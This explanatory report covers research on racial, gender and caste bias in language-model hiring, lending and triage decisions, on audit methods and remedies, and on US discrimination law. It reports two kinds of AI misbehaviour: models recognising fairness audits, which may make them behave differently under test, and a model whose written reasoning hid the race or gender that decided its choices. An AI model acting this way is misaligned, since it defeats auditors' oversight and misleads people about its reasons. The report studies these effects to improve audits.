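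The consistency scores help to separate the two explanations. Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India, had the largest gaps but no significant order among religions or castes, so its advice seems more erratic than biased against particular groups. Most other models had a significant but weak order. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to give higher figures to Jains and lower ones to Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 differed little between religions on average. Rewording the question or changing the language of the prompt often changed the order. Haiku's average gap for religion also fell from 17.2% in English to 8.1% in Hinglish.

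### Caste surnames in hiring

Many Indian surnames indicate caste, so auditors can use names to study caste much as American researchers use them to study race. In *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, Zaveri and Shah (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for names of people in a wide range of occupations. They looked for surnames from the Scheduled Castes, the groups once called untouchables, and the Scheduled Tribes, India's indigenous communities. These surnames made up less than 5% of the names, though the two groups make up about a third of the working population. Asking for names from every caste raised that share, but mostly in jobs that require less education.

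Zaveri and Shah then gave the models 12 engineering résumés and asked for a shortlist of three. They randomly assigned the résumés four Scheduled Caste surnames, four Scheduled Tribe surnames and four from everyone else, and repeated the test 1,000 times. Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe applicants made up two-thirds of the pool but received only 16% of the places on GPT-3.5's shortlists and 36% on GPT-4's. With GPT-3.5, an applicant from these groups therefore had about a 6% chance of selection, compared with 63% for the others. With GPT-4, the chances were about 14% and 48%.

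Later audits didn't find this pattern. *Invisible Filters* (2025) changed the names on Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste on language models' ratings of hireability, positive impression, self-promotion or storytelling, though with only 400 data points it could have missed a modest effect. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb had four newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score 210 résumés for 14 Indian jobs. Each résumé appeared with 80 different names, and Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe surnames made no significant difference to the scores.

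Some individual scores still differed widely. DeepSeek gave one version of a surgeon's résumé 30 points under the name Rahul Damor (a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname) and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Roy and colleagues chose such examples after seeing the results, and others differed in the opposite direction, so they are better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias.

The newer models may treat caste surnames more equally than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, but the studies also used different tasks. Zaveri and Shah made applicants compete for three places, which can turn a slight preference into a large gap, while the later studies compared scores. Equal average scores therefore don't rule out caste bias when an employer asks one of the newer models for a shortlist.

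## Why do audits of similar models reach opposite verdicts?

Audits of similar models often disagree because they differ in the kind of answer they require, the names they use, and how they handle ties and list order. In recent models, the effect of a name is usually so small that these differences can reverse it. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of race and gender. Two found that models favoured disadvantaged groups, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed cases, Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred female names when choosing between job candidates but suggested lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men.

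Lukk then gave the same task in different formats to the same 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models judged 600 requests for help with medical, rent or education costs, in which only the names indicated race and gender. When the models rated each request separately from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored on average 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed on average 0.067 positions below white claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below white claimants, a gap that chance could explain, and Black claimants showed no difference.

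The clear reversal is therefore small and limited to Asian claimants. The gap of 0.067 positions amounts to losing one place in about every 15 rankings.

### A test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications or cases in each field and paired each with the 40 names Lukk had used. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rated the applications and cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions on them and ranked them in groups of four. Including additional checks, the study used 40,726 requests.

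The team planned 36 comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian people against white people, and women against men, in each field and format. None of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Black applicants were still rated 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half the gap that Lukk found. Each difference would have counted as significant if it had been the only one tested. The study is therefore better evidence against a reversal than against any effect of names.

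### When does finding nothing mean something?

An audit can find no bias because there is none, or because the audit is too small to detect it. Researchers can distinguish the two with a planted control, adding a bias of known size to the data and checking whether their analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings.

| Disparity planted | Disparity recovered | 95% confidence interval |
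|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The control shows that the method would detect a substantial bias in triage rankings, but not necessarily one as small as those in dispute.

An equivalence test addresses small effects more directly. Instead of asking whether a gap differs from zero, it asks whether the data rule out a gap as large as a stated margin $\Delta$. If the estimated gap is $\hat{d}$ and its standard error is $s$, the result passes when:

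$$-\Delta < \hat{d} - 1.645\,s \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{d} + 1.645\,s < \Delta$$

The whole 90% confidence interval has to fit within the margin on both sides of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

The team's original 150 hiring rankings were too few to pass the equivalence test, so they added 600. Across all 750, the estimated gap was 0.008 positions in favour of Black applicants, with a standard error of 0.027. The interval, from −0.036 to +0.052, is inside the margin. This rules out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants. The evidence is somewhat weaker than if all 750 rankings had been planned from the start, because the team decided to add more after seeing the first result.

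The hiring ratings passed only narrowly, with an upper limit of 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090. The rankings in lending and triage are inconclusive because the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, about two and three and a half times the margin for rankings. In either field, the audit could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk reported.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. Asian claimants again ranked slightly lower and Black claimants again received higher ratings, but chance could explain both results. The reversal may depend on the aid requests or on the rules for answering.

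### Ratings, forced choices and list order

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports a much larger difference between answer formats. 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, chose between a man's and a woman's CV for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so the qualifications were balanced. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases. When they scored the same CVs one at a time, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model showed a significant gap.

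The same slight preference could produce both results, because a forced choice magnifies it, as in the tests by Bai and colleagues. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found a similar effect with pronouns, where bias often looked larger when they counted the words that models chose than when they measured the probabilities behind those choices. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), models could also favour different groups depending on whether they were asked to choose one patient or rank all the patients.

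Rankings also differ in whether they allow ties. Lukk's instructions didn't, while Vohra and Ravikiran's did. Some of Lukk's models gave tied ranks anyway, and the main analysis excluded those answers as invalid. Including them as differences of zero changed the racial estimates by at most 0.002 positions. But this check can't detect whether other models followed the instruction and ordered requests they would otherwise have tied. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that part of the reversal may come from forcing an order. Running the same requests with and without permission to tie would test this.

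The order of the candidates can matter more than their names. Rozado's models chose the first CV in 63.5% of cases. Suppose a model with the same tendency has no gender bias, but an auditor lists the man first in 60% of pairs. The model would choose the man 52.7% of the time (0.6 × 63.5 + 0.4 × 36.5), which would look like a 5.4-point bias against women. In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 positions. In standard deviations, that is about twice the largest demographic effect they measured in rankings, though the difference is too uncertain to show which effect is really larger.

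Order effects sometimes favour the second candidate. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. Auditors therefore have to balance the order of the candidates because they can't apply a standard correction.

### Prompts, names and model versions

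Changing the prompt can also reverse an audit's result. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a 2024 hiring audit by Haozhe An and colleagues found racial and gender patterns that varied with the prompt template. Gao and Kreiss made small changes to prompts from earlier studies of gender bias, and the bias often shifted or reversed.

Gao and Kreiss also tested six open models with prompts that mentioned gender or gave explicit instructions. On average, these additions moved roughly half of the probability between "he", "she" and "they", generally away from "he" and towards "they". This is partly because the task changed, since asking for "the gendered pronoun" that comes to mind differs from asking for any word.

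Simple paraphrases may matter less. In hiring, two rewordings by Vohra and Ravikiran changed the racial gap in ratings by no more than 0.02 points. Lukk found a larger effect after adding a criterion, who would benefit most, to the prompt. The typical gap between claimants whose need had an external cause and those who had caused their own need rose from $165 to $280. That gap concerns blame rather than race, but it shows how much a few words can change a model's decisions. Realistic details about the employer can also widen racial and gender gaps.

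*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* notes that names can suggest class and cultural background as well as race and gender. Wilson and Caliskan's earlier study of résumé rankings showed that choosing equally common names can even reverse a racial gap.

Auditors also choose names in different ways. *AgentFairBench* follows Bertrand and Mullainathan, who selected Black and white first names much more common in one racial group than the other. Lukk instead chose 40 full names whose owners survey respondents had rated as about equally competent and hardworking. This helps separate race from perceived ability, but it may exclude the names most likely to trigger a stereotype, so a small gap with these names doesn't rule out a larger one with others.

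Using several names per group at least prevents one unusual name from determining the result. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their analysis 40 times, leaving out a different name each time, and no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. But names are only one kind of cue, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that using a different cue for the same group can change the size and direction of the measured bias.

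Some audits conflict because the models themselves changed. Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap changed direction between 2023 models and later ones, so audits of GPT-3.5 and a newer model can disagree and both be right.

### When groups submit different applications

A paired audit requires each group to have the same applications, and a small mistake in assigning names can break this rule. Vohra and Ravikiran made such a mistake in their test of prompt wording and published the details.

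One test used 12 hiring applications and 40 names, but only some of the possible combinations. It assigned names by moving through the two lists in a regular pattern, so each application was paired with only some of the names. As a simplified example, suppose an auditor assigns names to 12 applications in the repeating order white, Black, Hispanic, Asian. Because 12 is a multiple of four, the first application gets a white name in every round and the second always gets a Black one. If the first application is stronger, white applicants will appear to receive better treatment.

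The table shows average hiring ratings. The last column shows how much weaker the applications with Black names were, measured by their ratings under the original prompt.

| Prompt | Black names | White names | Difference in application quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | 0.00 |
| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.43 |
| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.44 |
| First rewording, names reassigned | 3.23 | 3.17 | 0.00 |
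| Second rewording, names reassigned | 3.27 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The initial analysis estimated that Black applicants scored 0.32 points lower under the first rewording, a gap several times the size of the rating effects in dispute. When the team compared the same applications under both wordings, the rewording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 points. They then reassigned the names so that each application was paired with an equal number of names from each group, and the apparent penalty disappeared again.

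The full experiment didn't have this problem because it paired every application with every name. Such errors are most likely when researchers test only some of these pairings to save money. A large sample doesn't correct the error and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Tests that models recognise

Models can often detect that a prompt is a test of bias, which makes some findings of no bias hard to interpret. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests were identical except for names that suggested different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the claimants also described different situations, it did so in only 2% of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

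One explanation is that models behave better when they recognise an audit. But some of the increase in the average gap may be noise, because the averages ignore the direction of each model's gap and chance produces larger gaps when the requests differ. Equal treatment is also the right answer to identical requests, whether or not the model recognises an audit.

To investigate this, Vohra and Ravikiran added comparisons in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. The models tied all the candidates here too, as they did when only race differed, so the ties were not specific to race. In separate sessions, the team showed the models their earlier prompts and asked what each was for.

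| Applications in the comparison | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different, with names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question greatly overstates how often models recognise a test, because it includes the answer among its options. When models answered in their own words, they still identified most comparisons of identical applications as fairness tests, including those in which race didn't vary. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models rated the candidates equally because they recognised a test or because the applications were the same.

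Finding no bias in an obvious side-by-side audit is weak evidence about real use, where applications always differ. Models seem less likely to recognize an audit that shows them one application at a time. When asked to respond in their own words, the models didn't describe any of the single applications as a fairness test.

### Comparing a gap with the effect of trivial edits

Changing a name can alter a model's output either because the name suggests a group or because the model is sensitive to any change. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these explanations in four embedding models, the kind of software that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job advert. They edited the five highest-ranked résumés for each job and counted how many dropped out of the top five.

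Changing the name on a résumé to one associated with another race or gender removed the résumé from the top five in about 46% of cases. Replacing a name with another from the same group had a very similar effect. For Mistral's model, even replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five résumés. Most of the 46% therefore can't count as evidence of bias against a group.

With Mistral's model, 63% of the top résumés dropped out when a male name was changed to a female one, but only 28% did when a female name was changed to a male one. General sensitivity to edits wouldn't explain this imbalance. The other three models were more sensitive to changes from female to male names, so an average over all four would have hidden part of the pattern.

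Chatbots can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Instability Floors* by Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this in the repeated medical tests on six models mentioned earlier. For the main model, the rate of disagreement between repeated answers was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated the disagreement in three of four models that the team ran on its own computers, but a model hosted by another company still varied.

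A common measure in audits is the flip rate, the share of answers that change when the identity cue changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why it is a poor measure of bias. If the model says yes with probability $p_1$ to one version of a case and $p_2$ to the other, the expected flip rate is:

$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1) = \underbrace{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(p_1-p_2)^2}_{\text{bias}}$$

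Suppose a model approves the same case 50% of the time when the applicant is a woman and 60% of the time when the applicant is a man. The flip rate, the share of paired runs in which the two get different answers, is 50%. Random variation between runs accounts for 49 of those points, so a serious ten-point gap adds only one. An unbiased model can therefore have a high flip rate, and a flip rate no higher than the noise doesn't rule out bias. Auditors need to count how many changes favour each group, as in McNemar's test.

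### What a credible audit reports

A credible audit reports the size and direction of the gap, how much the results vary when nothing relevant changes, and the smallest gap it could have detected. If it finds no bias, it should also state which gaps the data rule out. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend that auditors test several answer formats, include a planted control, and check in every subsample that the groups have equivalent applications. Readers also need to know the exact model version, settings and prompt, how the auditors chose the names, and how they handled order, ties and refusals.

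Young and Matthews followed much of this advice in their pain-treatment audit. They compared patients on the same case with the same random seed, used more than one name per group and measured how often the same prompt gave different answers. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, running some models with written reasoning both on and off. On the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 comparisons ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on the ten-point pain scale. They stated that their evidence on opioids was much less precise, so readers can see which null results to rely on.

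Even a good audit covers only the uses it tests. An employer who wants a model to rank applicants needs evidence from rankings of realistic applications that differ in quality, with each group listed equally often in every position. Finding no bias in yes-or-no decisions wouldn't show that the model ranks applicants fairly.

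## What reduces the disparities, and what fails?

The most effective remedy tested for hiring disparities is to edit the model's internal representations of race and gender. In four open models, this cut average racial gaps of up to 12 percentage points to less than one. Many employers and lenders can't use it because it requires access to the model's internals. They can remove identity cues, add a fairness instruction to the prompt or have a person check the output, but large gaps can persist despite all three.

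### Removing identity cues

If an employer deletes a name or a stated race, the model can't react to it, which helps a lot when that detail was causing the gap. In the mortgage test by Bowen and colleagues described earlier, leaving race out of the prompt removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's interest rate gap.

The racial gap can persist after résumés are anonymised if other details reveal race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymised résumés for IT jobs saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 2.3 to 7.6 points, depending on the model. When names signalled race instead, the gaps were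 2.1 to 11.6 points.

An employer could delete colleges too, but would lose information about education. Lenders can delete even less, since they need to know where a property is. Agarwal and colleagues never told the models an applicant's race, and three of the four models still denied more applications from areas with large minority populations. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites Drage and Mackereth, who argue that vendors' claims to have removed race and gender from their models are based on a misunderstanding.

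Deleting one cue can also reverse a gap if the remaining cues have the opposite effect. In Törnberg's tests, models rated candidates with Black names slightly more hireable but writers of African American English much less hireable. Removing the names would remove the small advantage and leave the dialect penalty.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

A fairness instruction is easy to add to a prompt, and early results were promising. Tamkin and colleagues added various statements to their 70 yes-or-no questions for Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model in 2023. In one version, they told the model that discrimination was illegal. In another, they wrote that a technical quirk had forced the sender to include the person's full profile, and asked the model to decide as if the protected characteristics had been removed.

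Both statements cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes to only 54%. The new answers had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instructions mostly preserved the model's ranking of cases. But correlation can't detect a uniform shift, such as the model becoming stricter with everyone. The questions also had no correct answers, so the test couldn't show whether the decisions became better or worse.

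Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions no longer prevented gaps in interview rates when the prompt looked more like a real hiring task. They used 111 real IT résumés and changed only the name and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about equal opportunity. In the realistic version, they added a company's name, job locations and text from its careers page. The table shows the average gap across the four instructions. A positive number means a higher interview rate for Black candidates or women.

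| Model | Race, simple prompt | Race, with Meta's details | Gender, simple prompt | Gender, with Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.1 | +8.9 | +1.1 | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.5 | +8.4 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | +1.1 | +6.6 | +3.8 | +6.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.3 | +6.8 |

One of the instructions, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, prohibited favouring historically disadvantaged groups. The three commercial models still favoured Black candidates by 7 to 11 points under that instruction when the prompt included Meta's details. Removing the passage on diversity from Meta's text left gaps of similar size. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps favouring Black candidates.

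Stricter selection probably explains part of the increase. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's details, and a slight preference changes more outcomes when more decisions are close. But stricter selection doesn't explain all of it. At the 87% acceptance rate, a preference as strong in log-odds as the one Mistral showed with Meta's details would have produced a gap of about 5.5 points, but the actual gap was 1.9.

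These results show how large a gap can remain despite an instruction, but not how much the instruction helped, because the published comparisons include no realistic prompt without it. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, which might give a model more relevant grounds for its decisions.

Asking for a short explanation before the answer reduced the racial gaps, although GPT-4o's still averaged 3.9 points. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates widened the gaps again, to between 4.6 and 7.8 points. The explanations did not help detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision depended on the candidate's race or gender, and none of its written reasoning mentioned either. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams on the grounds that her government IT skills were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had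 the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

### Instructions in lending and pay

The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of fairness instructions by comparing a prompt that had none with three that did. One gave a general reminder of fair-lending law, another explicitly told the model to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, and the third assigned it the role of a fair-lending examiner.

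No instruction reduced the average denial gap in all four models. Telling the models to ignore demographics cut Llama 3.1 8B's gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, the largest improvement in the audit, but slightly raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. The examiner role raised Llama's gap to 14.1, and the legal reminder raised Qwen's to 6.8.

The instructions also affected the reasons for denial. Models chose the uninformative reason "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of 60 comparisons with the basic prompt, and in 35 with the legal reminder. With the basic prompt, Qwen gave more reasons when it denied applications from minority neighbourhoods, but the reminder reversed this difference. For Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, it then gave an average of 4.39 reasons, compared with 5.21 for the matched white neighbourhoods. It chose "Other" in 68.1% of the denials for Black neighbourhoods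 and 41.7% of those for white ones, so applicants from the Black neighbourhoods learned less about what to fix. An auditor who only counted reasons might miss this and see an improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues put the instructions in the system message, the part of a prompt that sets general rules. They didn't use the format each model was trained on, so the models may have given the instructions less weight than usual. Their results are better evidence that instructions have unpredictable effects than that any particular wording backfires.

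In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo gave seven models 120 real résumés and asked whether to hire each candidate, how qualified they were and what to pay them. Most of the models favoured women for hiring but recommended lower pay for them. The work began as a 2024 thesis, and its models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old.

In one study of hiring decisions, researchers added a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion to the prompt, asked the models for reasons, or did both. None of these changes consistently reduced the disparities. With one of the added prompts, Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire candidates overall.

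The study's bias score makes smaller improvements hard to see because it is based on p-values, which depend on sample size as well as the size of a gap. With thousands of answers per group, a prompt could halve a large gap and leave the score almost unchanged.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Instructions leave the model able to recognise a candidate's race or gender. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove that information while the model was running. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these lists, so moving an activation along one direction might make a candidate seem more male or more female to the model. The method has four steps:

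1. Run the model on short decision scenarios, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, about people from two groups. Average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number by its standard deviation, so that naturally large numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u_d$ for attribute $d$, either race or gender.
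3. Find where the two groups' averages fall along that direction. The point halfway between them is the neutral value $b_d$.
4. When the model reads a real application, move every activation $v$ to the neutral value along both directions:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\left(\langle v,u_d\rangle - b_d\right)u_d$$

The term $\langle v,u_d\rangle$ is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the average position is 2 for one group and 6 for the other, so the neutral value is 4. Activations at 5.5 and 2.5 both move to 4, while information in unrelated directions stays the same. Setting the position to zero is simpler, but it damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

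This table shows the results with Meta's details in the prompt, again averaged over the four instructions. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap, before and after | Gender gap, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.1, −0.5 | +0.3, −0.5 | 80%, 79% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.3, +0.2 | +2.6, +0.7 | 54%, 67% | −3.7 |
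| Gemma 3 27B | +3.8, +0.5 | +2.0, +1.1 | 83%, 87% | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6, −0.6 | +6.8, +2.4 | 40%, 33% | −0.1 |

The edit also reduced racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to less than 0.6 in a second test, which used General Motors' details and an instruction to be highly selective. This is encouraging because the directions came from short invented scenarios but worked on real résumés. According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan reduced racial bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

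However, the method can overcorrect. Before the edit, Gemma 3 12B favoured candidates from historically Black colleges by 7.6 points in the college test. After the edit, it favoured those from the mostly white colleges by 2.1 points on average, and by 4.5 under one of the instructions.

Editing the model to correct bias can also change how many candidates it accepts. Before the edit, Gemma 3 12B accepted about 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards, it accepted about 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't fit Gemma's results, because the new rate is higher than either group's earlier rate. With Mistral, the edit mostly lowered the rate for Black candidates to the rate for white candidates. These tests didn't measure whether the edited models still pick the strongest candidates, so an employer would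 need to check that.

A company can make this edit only to a model it runs itself, unless the model's developer offers the edit as a service. Karvonen and Marks tested two racial groups and two genders. Age, religion and combinations of traits would need their own directions and tests.

### Training towards a chosen distribution

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can permanently change a model's output. It suits tasks such as creating fictional workers or writing stories, where the problem is the overall mix of people. The developer first has to choose that mix. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) defines bias as any departure from a chosen distribution, which could be equal shares or real-world shares.

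They measure the departure with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's shares $q$ match the target shares $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_g p(g)\,\log\frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

The choice of target can greatly change the measured disparity. Women are about 21% of US software developers, but Jiang and colleagues report that they made up 8% of those in the model's output before extra training. That output has a divergence of 0.08 from the real-world share and 0.61 from an even split. Training towards the real-world share would make the output more accurate, but an even split might be better for a children's book about careers.

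Ordinary preference training is poorly suited to hitting either target. In direct preference optimisation, the pair-based method described earlier, suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$. The theoretical result is:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model's probability before training, $\pi$ is its probability afterwards, and $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the model to its starting point. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, a 60:40 preference multiplies the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which turns an even split into 98:2.

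Under this formula, perfectly balanced preferences should change nothing, so the formula can't explain why Jiang and colleagues' models collapsed to one gender per occupation when trained on balanced pairs. The team suggests that training on pairs is too aggressive and disrupts the probabilities, so training instability may add to the theoretical problem.

Their alternative separates choosing a group from writing the answer. The model first produces a hidden marker, such as 0 for a man or 1 for a woman, and then writes an answer to match. One part of the training objective uses KL divergence to make the markers appear in the target proportions. The other part rewards answers that fit their marker and penalises those that don't. The table shows, in percentage points, how far four small models were from each target for US occupations when the prompt asked for a worker's gender.

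| Model | Equal shares, before and after | Real-world shares, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.6, 6.1 | 13.0, 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.0, 5.4 | 15.9, 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6, 9.1 | 13.1, 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.9, 7.5 | 30.5, 6.8 |

Equal shares may be easier to learn because the target is the same for every occupation. Stating the desired proportions in the prompt generally didn't work, probably because each answer came from a separate conversation and the model had no access to its other answers. The training carried over reasonably well from British to American occupations and had little effect on general ability. But it barely changed the gender balance when the models wrote stories about a worker's day. In those stories, the distance from the target fell by at most one point for equal shares in the US. Developers therefore have to test the task that users will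 perform.

Shrestha and Srinivasan found that a similar objective cut Llama 3.1 8B's divergence from real-world shares by 57%, with a small loss in its ability to predict text. By their measure, the same model showed almost no bias relative to a 50:50 target before training, whereas Jiang and colleagues found it was 35.6 points from that target. Shrestha and Srinivasan compared the probabilities of whole sentences containing male or female words, which probably pulls the estimate towards 50:50 because the sentences are mostly identical. Jiang and colleagues counted answers, which is closer to what users see.

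Neither target is suitable for judging individual applicants. A model trained to shortlist women 50% of the time could favour weaker women in one pool and reject stronger women in another. It might close a gap or reverse it, depending on who applied. Correcting outcomes by group also raises legal questions.

### Putting a person in charge

Human review is the most common safeguard. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. This safeguard works only if reviewers notice and overrule biased recommendations.

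In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable screening rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for one of 16 jobs. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other.

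The first round had no AI recommendations. In the other three, the recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The team simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on how real embedding models had ranked similar résumés. The table's AI column shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates. Where there are two figures, the first is for high-status jobs and the second for low-status ones.

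| Recommendations | AI favours white candidates | Reviewers favour white candidates, high-status jobs | Reviewers favour white candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74%, 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26%, 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Completely pro-white | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Completely against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

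When the AI was moderately biased, the reviewers' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its own. When it was completely biased, they resisted somewhat but still followed it in 85% to 91% of cases. So human review can create a gap in either direction, even among people who choose evenly on their own.

Distrusting the AI didn't fully prevent it from influencing reviewers. When the AI favoured only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6 points less likely to favour white candidates than when they had no recommendations. Hiring experience didn't significantly affect the results.

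Before screening candidates, some participants took an implicit association test like those used in workplace bias training. They chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the specific before-and-after comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is a weak basis for relying on such training.

The experiment may overstate how readily recruiters defer to AI. Participants were recruited online for pay and had no stake in the hire, and the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. The team also discarded about a third of the original rounds, some because participants picked the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations.

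Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't solve this problem. A reviewer who sees one shortlist has little chance of spotting a moderate bias, which becomes visible only across many decisions. Employers could have reviewers choose before they see the AI's recommendation, since participants in the experiment chose fairly evenly without one. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers would keep their choice if the AI disagreed.

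## Who is liable in the United States when a model's output discriminates?

An employer or lender that discriminates by relying on a model is normally liable, even if another company built the tool. The company that built it may be liable too, which is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software. The court hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminated. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the law against unintended disparities, so the legal risk from them now comes mainly from private plaintiffs and the states.

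### Two legal tests

In a disparate treatment claim, courts usually ask about motive, meaning whether the employer or lender acted because of a protected characteristic. In a disparate impact claim, motive is irrelevant, because the plaintiff challenges a neutral practice for its effects. The Supreme Court established this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The burden of proof then moves between the two sides in three steps:

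1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer must prove that the practice is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

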